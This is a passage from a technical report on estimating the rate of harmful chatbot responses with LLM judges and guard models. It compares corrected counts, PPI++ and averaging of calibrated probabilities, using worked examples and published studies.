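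Fiedler gives a real example using biology questions, with an answer key in place of human labels. A judge read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. For Gemma 3 12B, whose true accuracy was 77%, the judge's $J$ was only 0.09. The Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 0 to 100%, while PPI++ gave 76% to 86% from the same labels. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ before relying on any correction, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low.

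*PPI++* reports that the tuned weight is essentially never worse than a weight of 0 or 1, but *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies only to large samples. With few labels, the evaluator's estimate of $\lambda$ is noisy. A single weight can also be a poor compromise if the judge is accurate on some kinds of response and nearly random on others.

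### Which correction is most precise

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods when the labelled sample is drawn at random from the population being measured. They prove that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any standard estimator can achieve. Ordinary prediction-powered inference has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still, unless the judge is perfect.

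In the simulations, people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 responses, and the judges had sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones, partly because the labelled samples were small. Twenty labels might include only three positives, and the estimated sensitivity then had a typical error of 0.3.

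Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated 10% of the 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models as the labelled sample. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes poorly, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end is wide enough to cover almost every possible win rate.

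Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it can handle a difference in the true rate between the labelled sample and the test set. These results don't contradict that recommendation, because Chen and colleagues assume that the two rates are the same and leave changes in the rate to future work. An evaluator with a random labelled sample from the target population should therefore use PPI++. One with only an older labelled set should consider Rogan–Gladen, provided that $J$ is high and the judge's error rates are likely to be the same on both sets.

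Chen and colleagues' theory also connects these corrections to averaging probabilities. Their most efficient estimator replaces each judge output with the share of responses with that output that people found harmful. In the example with 28 false alarms, that share is 72/100 for flagged responses and 4/300 for the rest. Since the judge flagged 24% of all responses, the average is 0.24 × 0.72 + 0.76 × 0.013, or 18.3%, the same as the PPI++ estimate. The two shares are calibrated probabilities for a judge with only two scores. With many scores, the relationship between score and share may be curved, which a single weight can't capture. In simulations with a three-point rating scale, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating a separate value for each rating.

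### When people's labels are enough

An evaluator with a random labelled sample could simply report the share of it that people found harmful. This estimate is unbiased, easy to explain and sometimes as precise as the corrected count.

The judge's usefulness depends on $r$, the correlation between its labels and the human labels. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that PPI++ with a very large test set reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a fraction $r^2$. In the example, the reduction is 61% with the more accurate judge and 6% with the less accurate one. The less accurate judge would save the evaluator only about 25 of the 400 labels.

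False alarms make the rate of a rare harm especially difficult to estimate. In the rare-harm example (a true rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%), suppose there are 1,000 random human labels and 10,000 judged responses. The human labels alone give an interval of roughly ±0.44 percentage points. Rogan–Gladen widens it to about ±1.05 points and ordinary prediction-powered inference to about ±0.93, while PPI++ narrows it only slightly, to about ±0.40. All these figures are approximate because only five harmful responses are expected in the human-labelled sample.

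Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than human labels alone, given the same number of random labels and an unlimited test set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the estimate is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. With their example judge, which has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it is never more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B was accurate enough either, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models' answers, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

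Chen and colleagues' Arena results suggest that PPI++ may not help much either when judges are weak. Each labelled sample contained only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula would give 90% intervals 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals, which also used the judges' labels and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

A judge can be more useful for deciding which responses people should read. In the rare-harm example, people could read the 244 responses the judge flagged and a random 756 that it passed. Each harmful response they found among the 756 would count as about 13 in the estimate. Usually they would find none, and the estimate would be the 0.45% from the flagged responses alone. If they found one, the estimate would be 0.58%.

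## Getting calibrated probabilities from a safety judge

A judge that only answers yes or no allows just two calibrated probabilities, one for each answer. Most judges can give a finer score, which lets an evaluator fit a full calibration curve. How much this helps depends on how the judge produces the score.

### Where the score comes from

Many judges are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Before a guard writes its verdict, it computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use the logits of the two verdict tokens and ignore the rest:

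$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

The score is 0.5 when the "safe" and "unsafe" logits are equal, and 0.88 when the "unsafe" logit is higher by 2. Some companies don't release the numbers needed to compute this score. For example, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini as a moderator, but the API didn't provide token probabilities.

Other guards have a classifier head, a small network that outputs a number instead of text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes one such guard, ResponseGuard. It condenses the request, the response and any image into one vector, compares that vector with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1.

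An evaluator can also run a judge several times and use the share of yes verdicts as the score. Five runs allow only six scores, and a judge whose verdict rarely changes between runs will score almost everything 0 or 1. GuardReasoner-VL-3B is a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. When Na resampled that reasoning five times per input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed.

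The last option is to ask the judge how confident it is. Hu had models rate their confidence in their own verdict from 1 to 10, so a 9 for "safe" corresponds to a harm score of 0.1. These ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model Hu compared, though they are coarser.

All of these scores still need calibrating. The token probability, for example, is only the probability that the judge will write "unsafe", and a judge can assign a probability near 1 to the wrong label.

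### A verdict followed by a list of categories

An evaluator who wants a rate for each kind of harm needs a score for each category. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, outputs a verdict followed by category codes, such as "unsafe" and then "S1, S3". The probability of the token "S3" is not a usable score for that category because it is conditional on the model having output "unsafe" and "S1". If the verdict is "safe", the model outputs no category codes, so there is no position at which to read a probability for "S3".

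Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, instead add up the probabilities of all outputs that contain the code. Suppose a guard writes "unsafe" with probability 0.6, followed by S1 with probability 0.7 or S3 with probability 0.3. After S1 it adds S3 with probability 0.6, and otherwise it stops. Two outputs contain S3:

- "unsafe, S1, S3", with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.252
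- "unsafe, S3", with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The score for S3 is their sum, 0.43. A real guard has too many possible outputs to list, so Praharaj and Kasundra follow only the most likely tokens at each step and limit the output length.

They tested this on about 2,300 synthetic texts, which language models had also helped to label. For Llama Guard 3, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.777 with the token's own probability to 0.906 with the sum. On BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human labels, it rose from 0.640 to 0.805. The summed scores therefore rank texts within a category better. Better ranking doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.43 means a 43% chance of harm, so each category still needs its own calibration curve.

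### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers normally compute it from the judge's confidence in its own verdict, which is $s$ for "unsafe" and $1-s$ for "safe". They sort $N$ responses into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

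Here $|B_m|$ is the number of responses in bin $m$. A judge that assigns 95% confidence to every verdict but is right only 75% of the time has an ECE of 20%.

An ECE of zero does not guarantee that a judge's average score matches the true rate of harmful responses. Suppose a judge scores half of the responses 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so it is 90% confident in every verdict. If 80% of the first half are harmful and none of the second, then 90% of its verdicts are right and its ECE is zero. But its average score is 50%, and the true rate is 40%. An evaluator who wants a rate should bin responses by harm score and compare each bin's average score with its share of harmful responses. Here, the comparison would show an error of ten percentage points in both halves.

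The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score reflects both how well calibrated the judge is and how well it separates harmful responses from harmless ones. It also depends on how common harm is. If 0.5% of responses are harmful, a judge that gives every response a probability of 0.005 has a Brier score of about 0.005. Its average probability equals the true harm rate, even though it cannot tell one response from another.

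A third measure, the negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the judge gave to the true label. It rises sharply with confident mistakes. A harmless response has a loss of 0.9 if the judge gave it a 0.6 probability of being harmful, and 4.6 if the judge gave it 0.99. Several calibration methods minimise this measure.

### Fitting the calibration curve

Binning is the simplest method. The evaluator sorts the human-labelled sample into bins by score and computes the share of harmful responses in each bin. If people labelled 6 of the 50 responses with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 as harmful, every response in that range gets a probability of 0.12. Narrow bins contain few labels, so their shares are noisy, while wide bins give the same probability to responses with quite different scores.

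Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. The algorithm sorts the labelled responses from lowest to highest score and starts with each one in its own bin, so each bin's share of harmful responses is 0 or 1. It then merges any bin that has a higher share than the next one up, and repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises. Six responses labelled 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score would get the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The zeros and ones are unreliable with so small a sample, and isotonic regression generally needs many more labels than fitting a simple curve does.

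Platt scaling fits such a curve, with only two parameters. The evaluator converts each score to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and computes

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}},$$

using the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimise the negative log-likelihood on the labelled sample. The parameter $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ moves them all up or down. With $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.12 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.55. Platt scaling works with modest samples but fits badly if the true curve has a different shape.

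Temperature scaling removes $b$ and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature $T$:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

This temperature is separate from the one that controls random word choice. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and doesn't move, so no score crosses 0.5. Labels set at a threshold of 0.5 therefore stay the same, and so does the thresholded count.

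The average does change. In the earlier example, ten responses had a count of 20% and an average score of 35%. Their average score would be 39% with $T = 2$ and 29% with $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, each score moves toward 0 or 1 and the average approaches the count.

Temperature scaling is risky for estimating rates because it cannot lower all the scores together. Binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling make the average probability in the labelled sample equal the share of responses that people found harmful, but temperature scaling doesn't ensure this. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.01 into 0.09, so if nearly all responses are harmless and score 0.01, the estimated rate rises from about 1% to about 9%.

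### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets in 2024. On four datasets of responses, the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built on Llama 2. Some guards, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard was accurate, with an $F_1$ of 92.8%, but poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

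Liu and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless but worded like dangerous ones. Applying these temperatures to the response datasets reduced Llama Guard's average ECE from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which requires no labels. They had each guard score a blank input, then divided its other scores by the result. This improved calibration on prompts for five of six guards, but it raised MD-Judge's ECE on responses to 33.3%.

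A temperature works better when the evaluator fits it on data similar to the data being scored. Hu combined about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, with half of the items harmful, and gave them to six general-purpose models, whose ECE ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

That improvement may not make the estimated rate more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst-calibrated of the six, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 54%. If temperature scaling lowered its confidence in every verdict to 54%, its ECE would be about zero, but its average score would be about 53% no matter how few responses were harmful.

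Guards that reason before giving a verdict can produce scores that are almost all 0 or 1. Na found this for 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL-3B's scores, probably because the guard's written reasoning had already determined the verdict. Averaging these scores gives almost the same rate as counting labels, and temperature scaling cannot change a score that is exactly 0 or 1. As with any yes-or-no judge, evaluators can still use human labels to estimate one probability for the flagged responses and another for the rest.

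ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. This is promising, but Na was testing his own model and does not state which data he used to fit the temperature. He also tested only one reasoning guard. Hu's results suggest that reasoning doesn't always push scores to the extremes. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, had an accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 10.9%, but its ECE would have been 18.5% if all its scores had been 0 or 1.

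*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard that estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a score. The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so the scores will tend to be too high when harm is rare.

They compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards on seven datasets, four of prompts and three of responses. The table shows six of the guards. The averages for responses come from the separate results for SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response.

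| Guard | ECE, all seven datasets | ECE, response datasets | Brier score, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.0% | 0.0845 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 12.2% | 0.0984 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.1037 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 6.5% | 0.1081 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 8.9% | 0.1129 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 8.8% | 0.2071 |

LLaDA-Guard has the lowest overall ECE and Brier score of all 13 models. But its ECE advantage comes from prompts, especially harmless ones that look dangerous. To estimate a harmful-output rate, an evaluator needs to judge responses, and on those WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian do about as well. Even LLaDA-Guard's ECE varied from 1.9% on XSTest-Response to 14.2% on BeaverTails.

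Published figures for the same guard can also differ. Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's ECE on BeaverTails at 23.2%, while Lek and colleagues measured it at 12.7%. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a published calibration result applies to a new set of responses.

The prompt can distort a guard's score for the response. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the average harm score by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for WildGuard and 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect earlier with blank responses, which Llama Guard 3 gave an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. Safety tests consist largely of unsafe prompts, so raw scores from such a guard could make a model that refuses properly look harmful. The labelled sample used for calibration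 needs to include responses to the same kind of prompt.

### Choosing which responses people label

When harm is rare, a random sample contains few high-scoring responses. Suppose a judge gives 9,500 of 10,000 responses a score below 0.1, 400 a score between 0.1 and 0.5, and 100 a score above 0.5. A random sample of 300 would include only about three from the top group, too few to estimate how often high-scoring responses are harmful.

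The evaluator could instead label 100 responses from each group and weight them by the inverse of their chance of selection. Each labelled response stands for 95 responses in the bottom group, 4 in the middle group and 1 in the top group. If people find 1 harmful response in the bottom group, 10 in the middle and 60 in the top, the weighted total is 95 + 40 + 60 = 195, or about 2% of the 10,000. Without weights, the estimate would be 71 out of 300, or 24%.

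Calibrating with Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression also requires weighting the labels, because the first two fit one curve to all the responses and isotonic regression can merge responses from different groups. Binning by these same groups would work without weights, because every response in a group had the same chance of selection. When weights are large, a single label can change the estimate a lot. In the example, one harmful response in the bottom group accounts for almost half the estimated rate, so it would be sensible to label more responses from that group.

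### A mental-health chatbot

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to estimate how often Ash, a mental-health chatbot, applied various therapy techniques in a pilot study with 299 US adults. The estimation problem is the same for harms.

Hull and colleagues divided the conversations into segments containing six chatbot turns. They had Claude Opus 5 label segments from 50 participants, then trained a classifier for each technique on those labels. The training gave segments with the technique the same total weight as segments without it, as if the technique appeared in half of all segments. This inflated the scores for rare techniques.

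To correct the scores, they selected 4,549 segments from the other participants by score, recorded each segment's chance of selection, and split the segments into three parts. They used one part to fit a weighted isotonic regression, one to estimate error rates and one to test the results. The separate test matters because the average prediction from isotonic regression always matches the average label in the data used to fit it. The table gives the results on the test part.

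| Category | Observed share | Raw average score | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic validation | 94.0% | 82.9% | 96.6% |
| Pattern interpretation | 49.9% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| Cognitive reappraisal | 49.3% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Collaborative process | 49.0% | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| Non-clinical and session management | 39.7% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| Behavioural activation | 33.8% | 45.3% | 36.0% |
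| Psychoeducation | 28.0% | 43.4% | 29.3% |
| Communication coaching | 18.8% | 33.8% | 19.4% |
| Support mobilisation | 15.8% | 34.9% | 14.8% |
| Experiential and metaphor-based techniques | 15.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| Grounding and emotion regulation | 8.5% | 27.8% | 8.3% |

Hull and colleagues do not say who labelled these segments, so the observed shares may reflect a language model's judgement rather than people's. Three clinical psychologists reviewed 55 other excerpts. At least two of them agreed with the classifiers on 41 of the 44 excerpts the classifiers had marked as containing a technique, and on all 11 others.

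Calibration reduced the average gap between the estimated and observed shares from 11.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The largest improvements were for uncommon techniques. For grounding, the raw average was more than three times the observed share, and the calibrated average was within 0.2 points of it. The estimates for three categories got slightly worse, but their raw averages had already been within four points of the observed shares.

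The estimate for experiential and metaphor-based techniques was still 9.4 points too high. Hull and colleagues consider it the least reliable estimate and note that its classifier was also the worst at identifying positive segments. But a weak classifier doesn't by itself bias a calibrated average. Chance differences between the fitting and test segments could also have caused the gap, particularly if a few positive segments had large weights.

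## Averaging calibrated probabilities

If a judge's probabilities are calibrated on the population being measured, their mean equals that population's true rate in expectation, even if the judge barely distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones.

### Why the average equals the true rate

Write $p = c(s)$ for a response's calibrated probability, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p] = p$. Averaging both sides over the population gives

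$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[y \mid p]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[y] = \theta.$$

The second equality is the law of total expectation. If you split a population into groups and average the group means, weighted by group size, you get the overall mean. The mean over a random sample equals the overall mean in expectation, so the judge doesn't have to score every response.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses in a day, and the calibration curve assigns them only three different probabilities.

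| Calibrated probability | Responses | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The mean probability is 3,900/100,000, or 3.9%, which is also the expected share of harmful responses. A threshold can only include or exclude whole groups, so the thresholded rate must be 0%, 2%, 10% or 100%.

A much weaker judge might give half of the same responses a calibrated probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.028. A threshold of 0.5 would give a rate of zero, but the mean is still 3.9%. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, point out that a classifier can even be perfectly calibrated on a labelled sample by predicting that sample's overall share for every item, in which case the average only repeats the rate that people found.

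### Errors that cancel in the average

A correct average doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the judge gives half of the responses a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.1, but the true rates are 10% and 30%, respectively. The average is 20%, which is correct, even though the judge ranks the two halves in the wrong order. If another model's responses get 0.3 four times out of five and 0.1 otherwise, and the true rate at each probability is the same as before, the average will be 26% but the true rate will be 14%.

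Errors can also cancel among responses with the same score. Suppose 20% of the responses assigned a probability of 0.2 are harmful, but the rate is 5% for short responses and 35% for long ones. The probability is calibrated, and the average over all the responses is right. An evaluator who used the same calibration curve to estimate the rate for short responses alone would get 20%, four times the true rate.

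*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) proves that calibration and prevalence estimation are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to one would provide a perfect solution to the other. This is consistent with the examples above, because a perfect method of estimating rates would have to do much more than get one overall rate right. It would have to work on every set of responses, including the set with a score of exactly 0.4, and the rate in that set is the calibrated probability for 0.4.

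### Three sources of error

In practice the evaluator has only an estimated curve, $\hat c$, and may have the judge score only $n$ of the $N$ responses in the population. Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, separate the errors that result. In this report's notation, the difference between the estimate and the actual share of harmful responses is

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{sample}}\hat c(s_i) - \frac1N\sum_{\text{all}}\hat c(s_i)}_{\text{which responses were scored}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{all}}\bigl(c(s_i)-y_i\bigr)}_{\text{how the labels fell}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{all}}\bigl(\hat c(s_i)-c(s_i)\bigr)}_{\text{error in the curve}}.$$

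The first part is ordinary sampling error. Its variance is $(1-n/N)V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of the probabilities. This error is zero when the judge has scored everything.

The second part arises because a probability doesn't determine the label. Each of the 2,000 responses with a probability of 0.7 is either harmful or harmless, so the number of harmful ones will rarely be exactly 1,400, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. If the labels are independent given the scores, the variance is $W/N$, where $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. Scoring more responses from the same population doesn't reduce this part, which shrinks only as the population grows and is zero if the target is the rate over an unlimited population.

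Neither $n$ nor $N$ reduces the third part. For a curve made of bins, its variance is roughly

$$\sum_b w_b^2\,\frac{c_b(1-c_b)}{m_b},$$

where $w_b$ is the share of all responses in bin $b$, $c_b$ is the share of those that are harmful, and $m_b$ is the number of human labels in the bin.

The table applies these formulas to the first judge, with the human labels split equally among its three groups. The figures are standard errors, in percentage points, for a rate of 3.9%.

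| Source of error | 1,000 scored, 300 human labels | 100,000 scored, 300 human labels | 1,000 scored, 3,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which responses the judge scored | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| How the labels fell | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error in the curve | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Scoring a hundred times as many responses with the judge barely improves the estimate, but collecting ten times as many human labels cuts the total error by more than half.

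The evaluator can also reduce the error in the curve by distributing the labels differently among the groups. Nearly nine-tenths of the curve's variance comes from the lowest group, which contains 90% of the responses. One method Wu and Resnick suggest is Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here it would put about 205 of the 300 labels in the lowest group, 74 in the middle and 21 in the top, and reduce the error from 0.96 to 0.75 points.

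$V$ and $W$ also determine how much a judge improves on the precision of human labels alone. They always add to $\theta(1-\theta)$, and a judge that separates responses well has a large $V$ and a small $W$. If people label $m$ randomly chosen responses, the error in the curve has a variance of about $W/m$, compared with $\theta(1-\theta)/m$ for the human labels alone. For the three-group judge, $W$ is 69% of the total, so 300 labels combined with many judge scores are about as precise as 430 labels without a judge. For the weaker judge, $W$ is 99.7% of the total, so the same 300 labels are only about as precise as 301 without a judge.

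### Estimating rare violations on social networks

Facebook was an early user of this method. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that produces daily estimates for hundreds of groups of rules on violations such as hate speech and pornography. For each group, a classifier scores every item, and people label about 1,000 items a day. The system fits a binned calibration curve and averages the calibrated probabilities.

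Some of the rates are as low as 1 in 100,000, so a day's labels may include no violations. Simple binning would then estimate a rate of zero, and so would every round of bootstrapping, which resamples the labelled items to see how much the estimate varies. Torabi and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model that adds a fraction of an imaginary violation, and the same fraction of an imaginary non-violation, to each bin. With five bins the fraction is 0.2, so a bin with 1,000 labels and no violations gets a rate of about 0.02%. They report an upper bound that the true rate has a 2.5% chance of exceeding.

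In tests on 30,000 simulated labels with a true rate of 0.03%, the upper bound was too low about as often as intended, but the 95% interval averaged 0.04 percentage points wide, wider than the rate itself. At a true rate of 0.26%, where the calibration curve varied more, the method needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The simulations drew their labels from curves that experts had fitted by hand to past data, so they test the intervals more than whether the curves are realistic.

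Torabi and colleagues also found that the violation rate often dropped at the highest scores, because the platform had already removed most of the violating content there. Isotonic regression would fit such data badly because its curve can never decrease. Safety evaluators could have the same problem if they measure a chatbot's responses after a filter has blocked the highest-scoring ones.

Pinterest has used a similar system since January 2026 to measure how often users see certain kinds of content. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, report that error in the calibration curve often accounts for most of the interval's width, even though the system averages over complete logs of what users saw. A larger calibration sample would reduce this error, but the cost of labels limits its size. In about 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained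 the estimate from the reference labels 92% of the time. Some shortfall is expected because the reference estimates also have sampling error. A language model supplied the labels for both the curve and the audits, so the audits would not reveal its consistent mistakes.

### Tests of averaging against counting

Forman had dismissed averaging. Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*, objected that earlier researchers had rejected the idea "without a deep analysis". They averaged a classifier's probabilities and then rescaled the result in the same way that the Rogan–Gladen formula rescales a count:

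$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar p - \bar p_0}{\bar p_1 - \bar p_0}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average probability in the new data, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_0$ are the averages for known positives and known negatives. If $\bar p_1$ is 0.6 and $\bar p_0$ is 0.1, a raw average of 15% becomes 10%. Bella and colleagues found that this method worked reasonably well, and concluded that probabilities capture more information than thresholded labels.

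Card and Smith tested averaging without the rescaling, on data that had changed naturally over time. They trained classifiers on documents from one period and estimated the share of positives in a later one. They tuned each classifier for low calibration error instead of high $F_1$, then averaged its probabilities. Readers had assigned the labels in two of the datasets, one of news articles and one of Amazon reviews that users had voted helpful or unhelpful. In two others, the label was fixed before the text was written, such as the city a Yelp review was about.

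Calibrated averaging had the lowest average error on both reader-labelled datasets, with both small and large training samples. It improved most clearly on the news articles, where it beat most of the other methods by a statistically significant margin. Thresholded counts did worse on average than assuming that the share had stayed the same since the training period. Averaging without tuning for calibration also did not beat that assumption with only 500 labelled documents. On the other two datasets, no method was significantly better than all the rest.

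Corrected counts did even worse than raw counts on the reader-labelled data. They did much better than averaging in a side experiment on tweets, but there Card and Smith had deleted positive or negative items to create a large artificial change in the share of positives. Safety labels resemble the news labels because people assign them after reading a response, so the results from natural changes in the news data are probably the better guide.

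Card and Smith also argue that researchers who can sample from the target population should almost certainly label a random sample and report the share of positives. In a simulation, this beat averaging at every sample size, but they trained their classifier only on those same labels. A safety judge is normally already trained, so its scores can add information that the labelled sample lacks, as the three-group judge's did.

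Forman's concern about changing data remains common. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition in estimating class shares, counting can be expected to do worse the more the new data differ from the training set. This is a premise of the competition and doesn't show whether averaging does better.

### SignalCount

SignalCount estimates how many records in a customer database match a description a user types, such as customers who complained about a particular problem. It is a useful test because averaging, counting and corrected counting all used the same scores.

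A fast classifier scores up to 1,000 randomly chosen records. An isotonic calibration curve turns each score into the probability that a slower language model would accept the record as a match. The system then multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. The fast classifier corresponds to the judge in this report, and the language model's verdicts correspond to the human labels.

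Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues compared the methods on 208 estimates with at least one true match. They always fitted the corrections and the tuned threshold on other customers' data. The errors below are relative to the true count, so an estimate of 130 matches when there are 100 has an error of 30%.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Counting, threshold 0.35 (tuned) | 21.6% |
| Averaging | 29.6% |
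| Rogan–Gladen correction of the count | 52.5% |
| Bella and colleagues' rescaled average | 83.8% |
| Counting, threshold 0.9 | 88.3% |
| Counting, threshold 0.1 | 157.5% |

Counting with a tuned threshold had a lower median error than averaging, but its result depended heavily on the threshold, and its intervals were less reliable. The nominal 90% intervals around the counts contained the true count 88.9% of the time overall, but only 77.5% of the time when more than a fifth of the records matched. The intervals around the averages had 91.3% coverage overall.

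When fewer than 1% of records matched a criterion, both corrections estimated zero every time. The Rogan–Gladen formula does this when the share of records flagged is no higher than the assumed false positive rate. The classifier's false positive rate on these rare criteria must therefore have been lower than its average across all criteria, so subtracting the average removed the real matches too. Averaging the calibrated probabilities overestimated the total for these criteria by 45%.

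A larger study covered 2,119 estimates for hundreds of customers. For customers whose data was not used to fit it, the 90% interval contained the true count 92.0% of the time, but its median width was 1.59 times the true count. Most of that coverage comes from an allowance for error in the curve. To set it, Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues measured how far past estimates had missed and widened the interval enough to include about 95% of the true counts on each side. Without the allowance, coverage in the smaller study fell to 54.3%. Reducing the sample from 1,000 records to 500 changed the median error only from 29.3% to 29.5%, as the decomposition predicts when error in the curve dominates.

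These results are limited evidence about safety rates. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues used a language model's verdicts as the truth in every comparison and didn't check them against human labels. All four work for OuterSignal, the company behind the system, and can't release the data because it consists of customers' records. The comparison of methods also used data from fewer than 25 customers and an early version of the calibration curve.

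For safety evaluators, the study's most important finding is that the early curve overestimated matches for rare criteria and underestimated them for common ones. Over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, its probabilities added up to 1.01 times the number of matches, so it was nearly unbiased overall. But its estimates added up to 2.26 times the true total for criteria that matched under 1% of records, and 0.90 times for those that matched over 20%. This happened because the curve gave each score a single probability, averaged across all criteria. If 30% of records with a score of 0.5 match a rare criterion and 60% match a common one, a shared probability between those rates will be too high for the rare criterion and too low for the common one.

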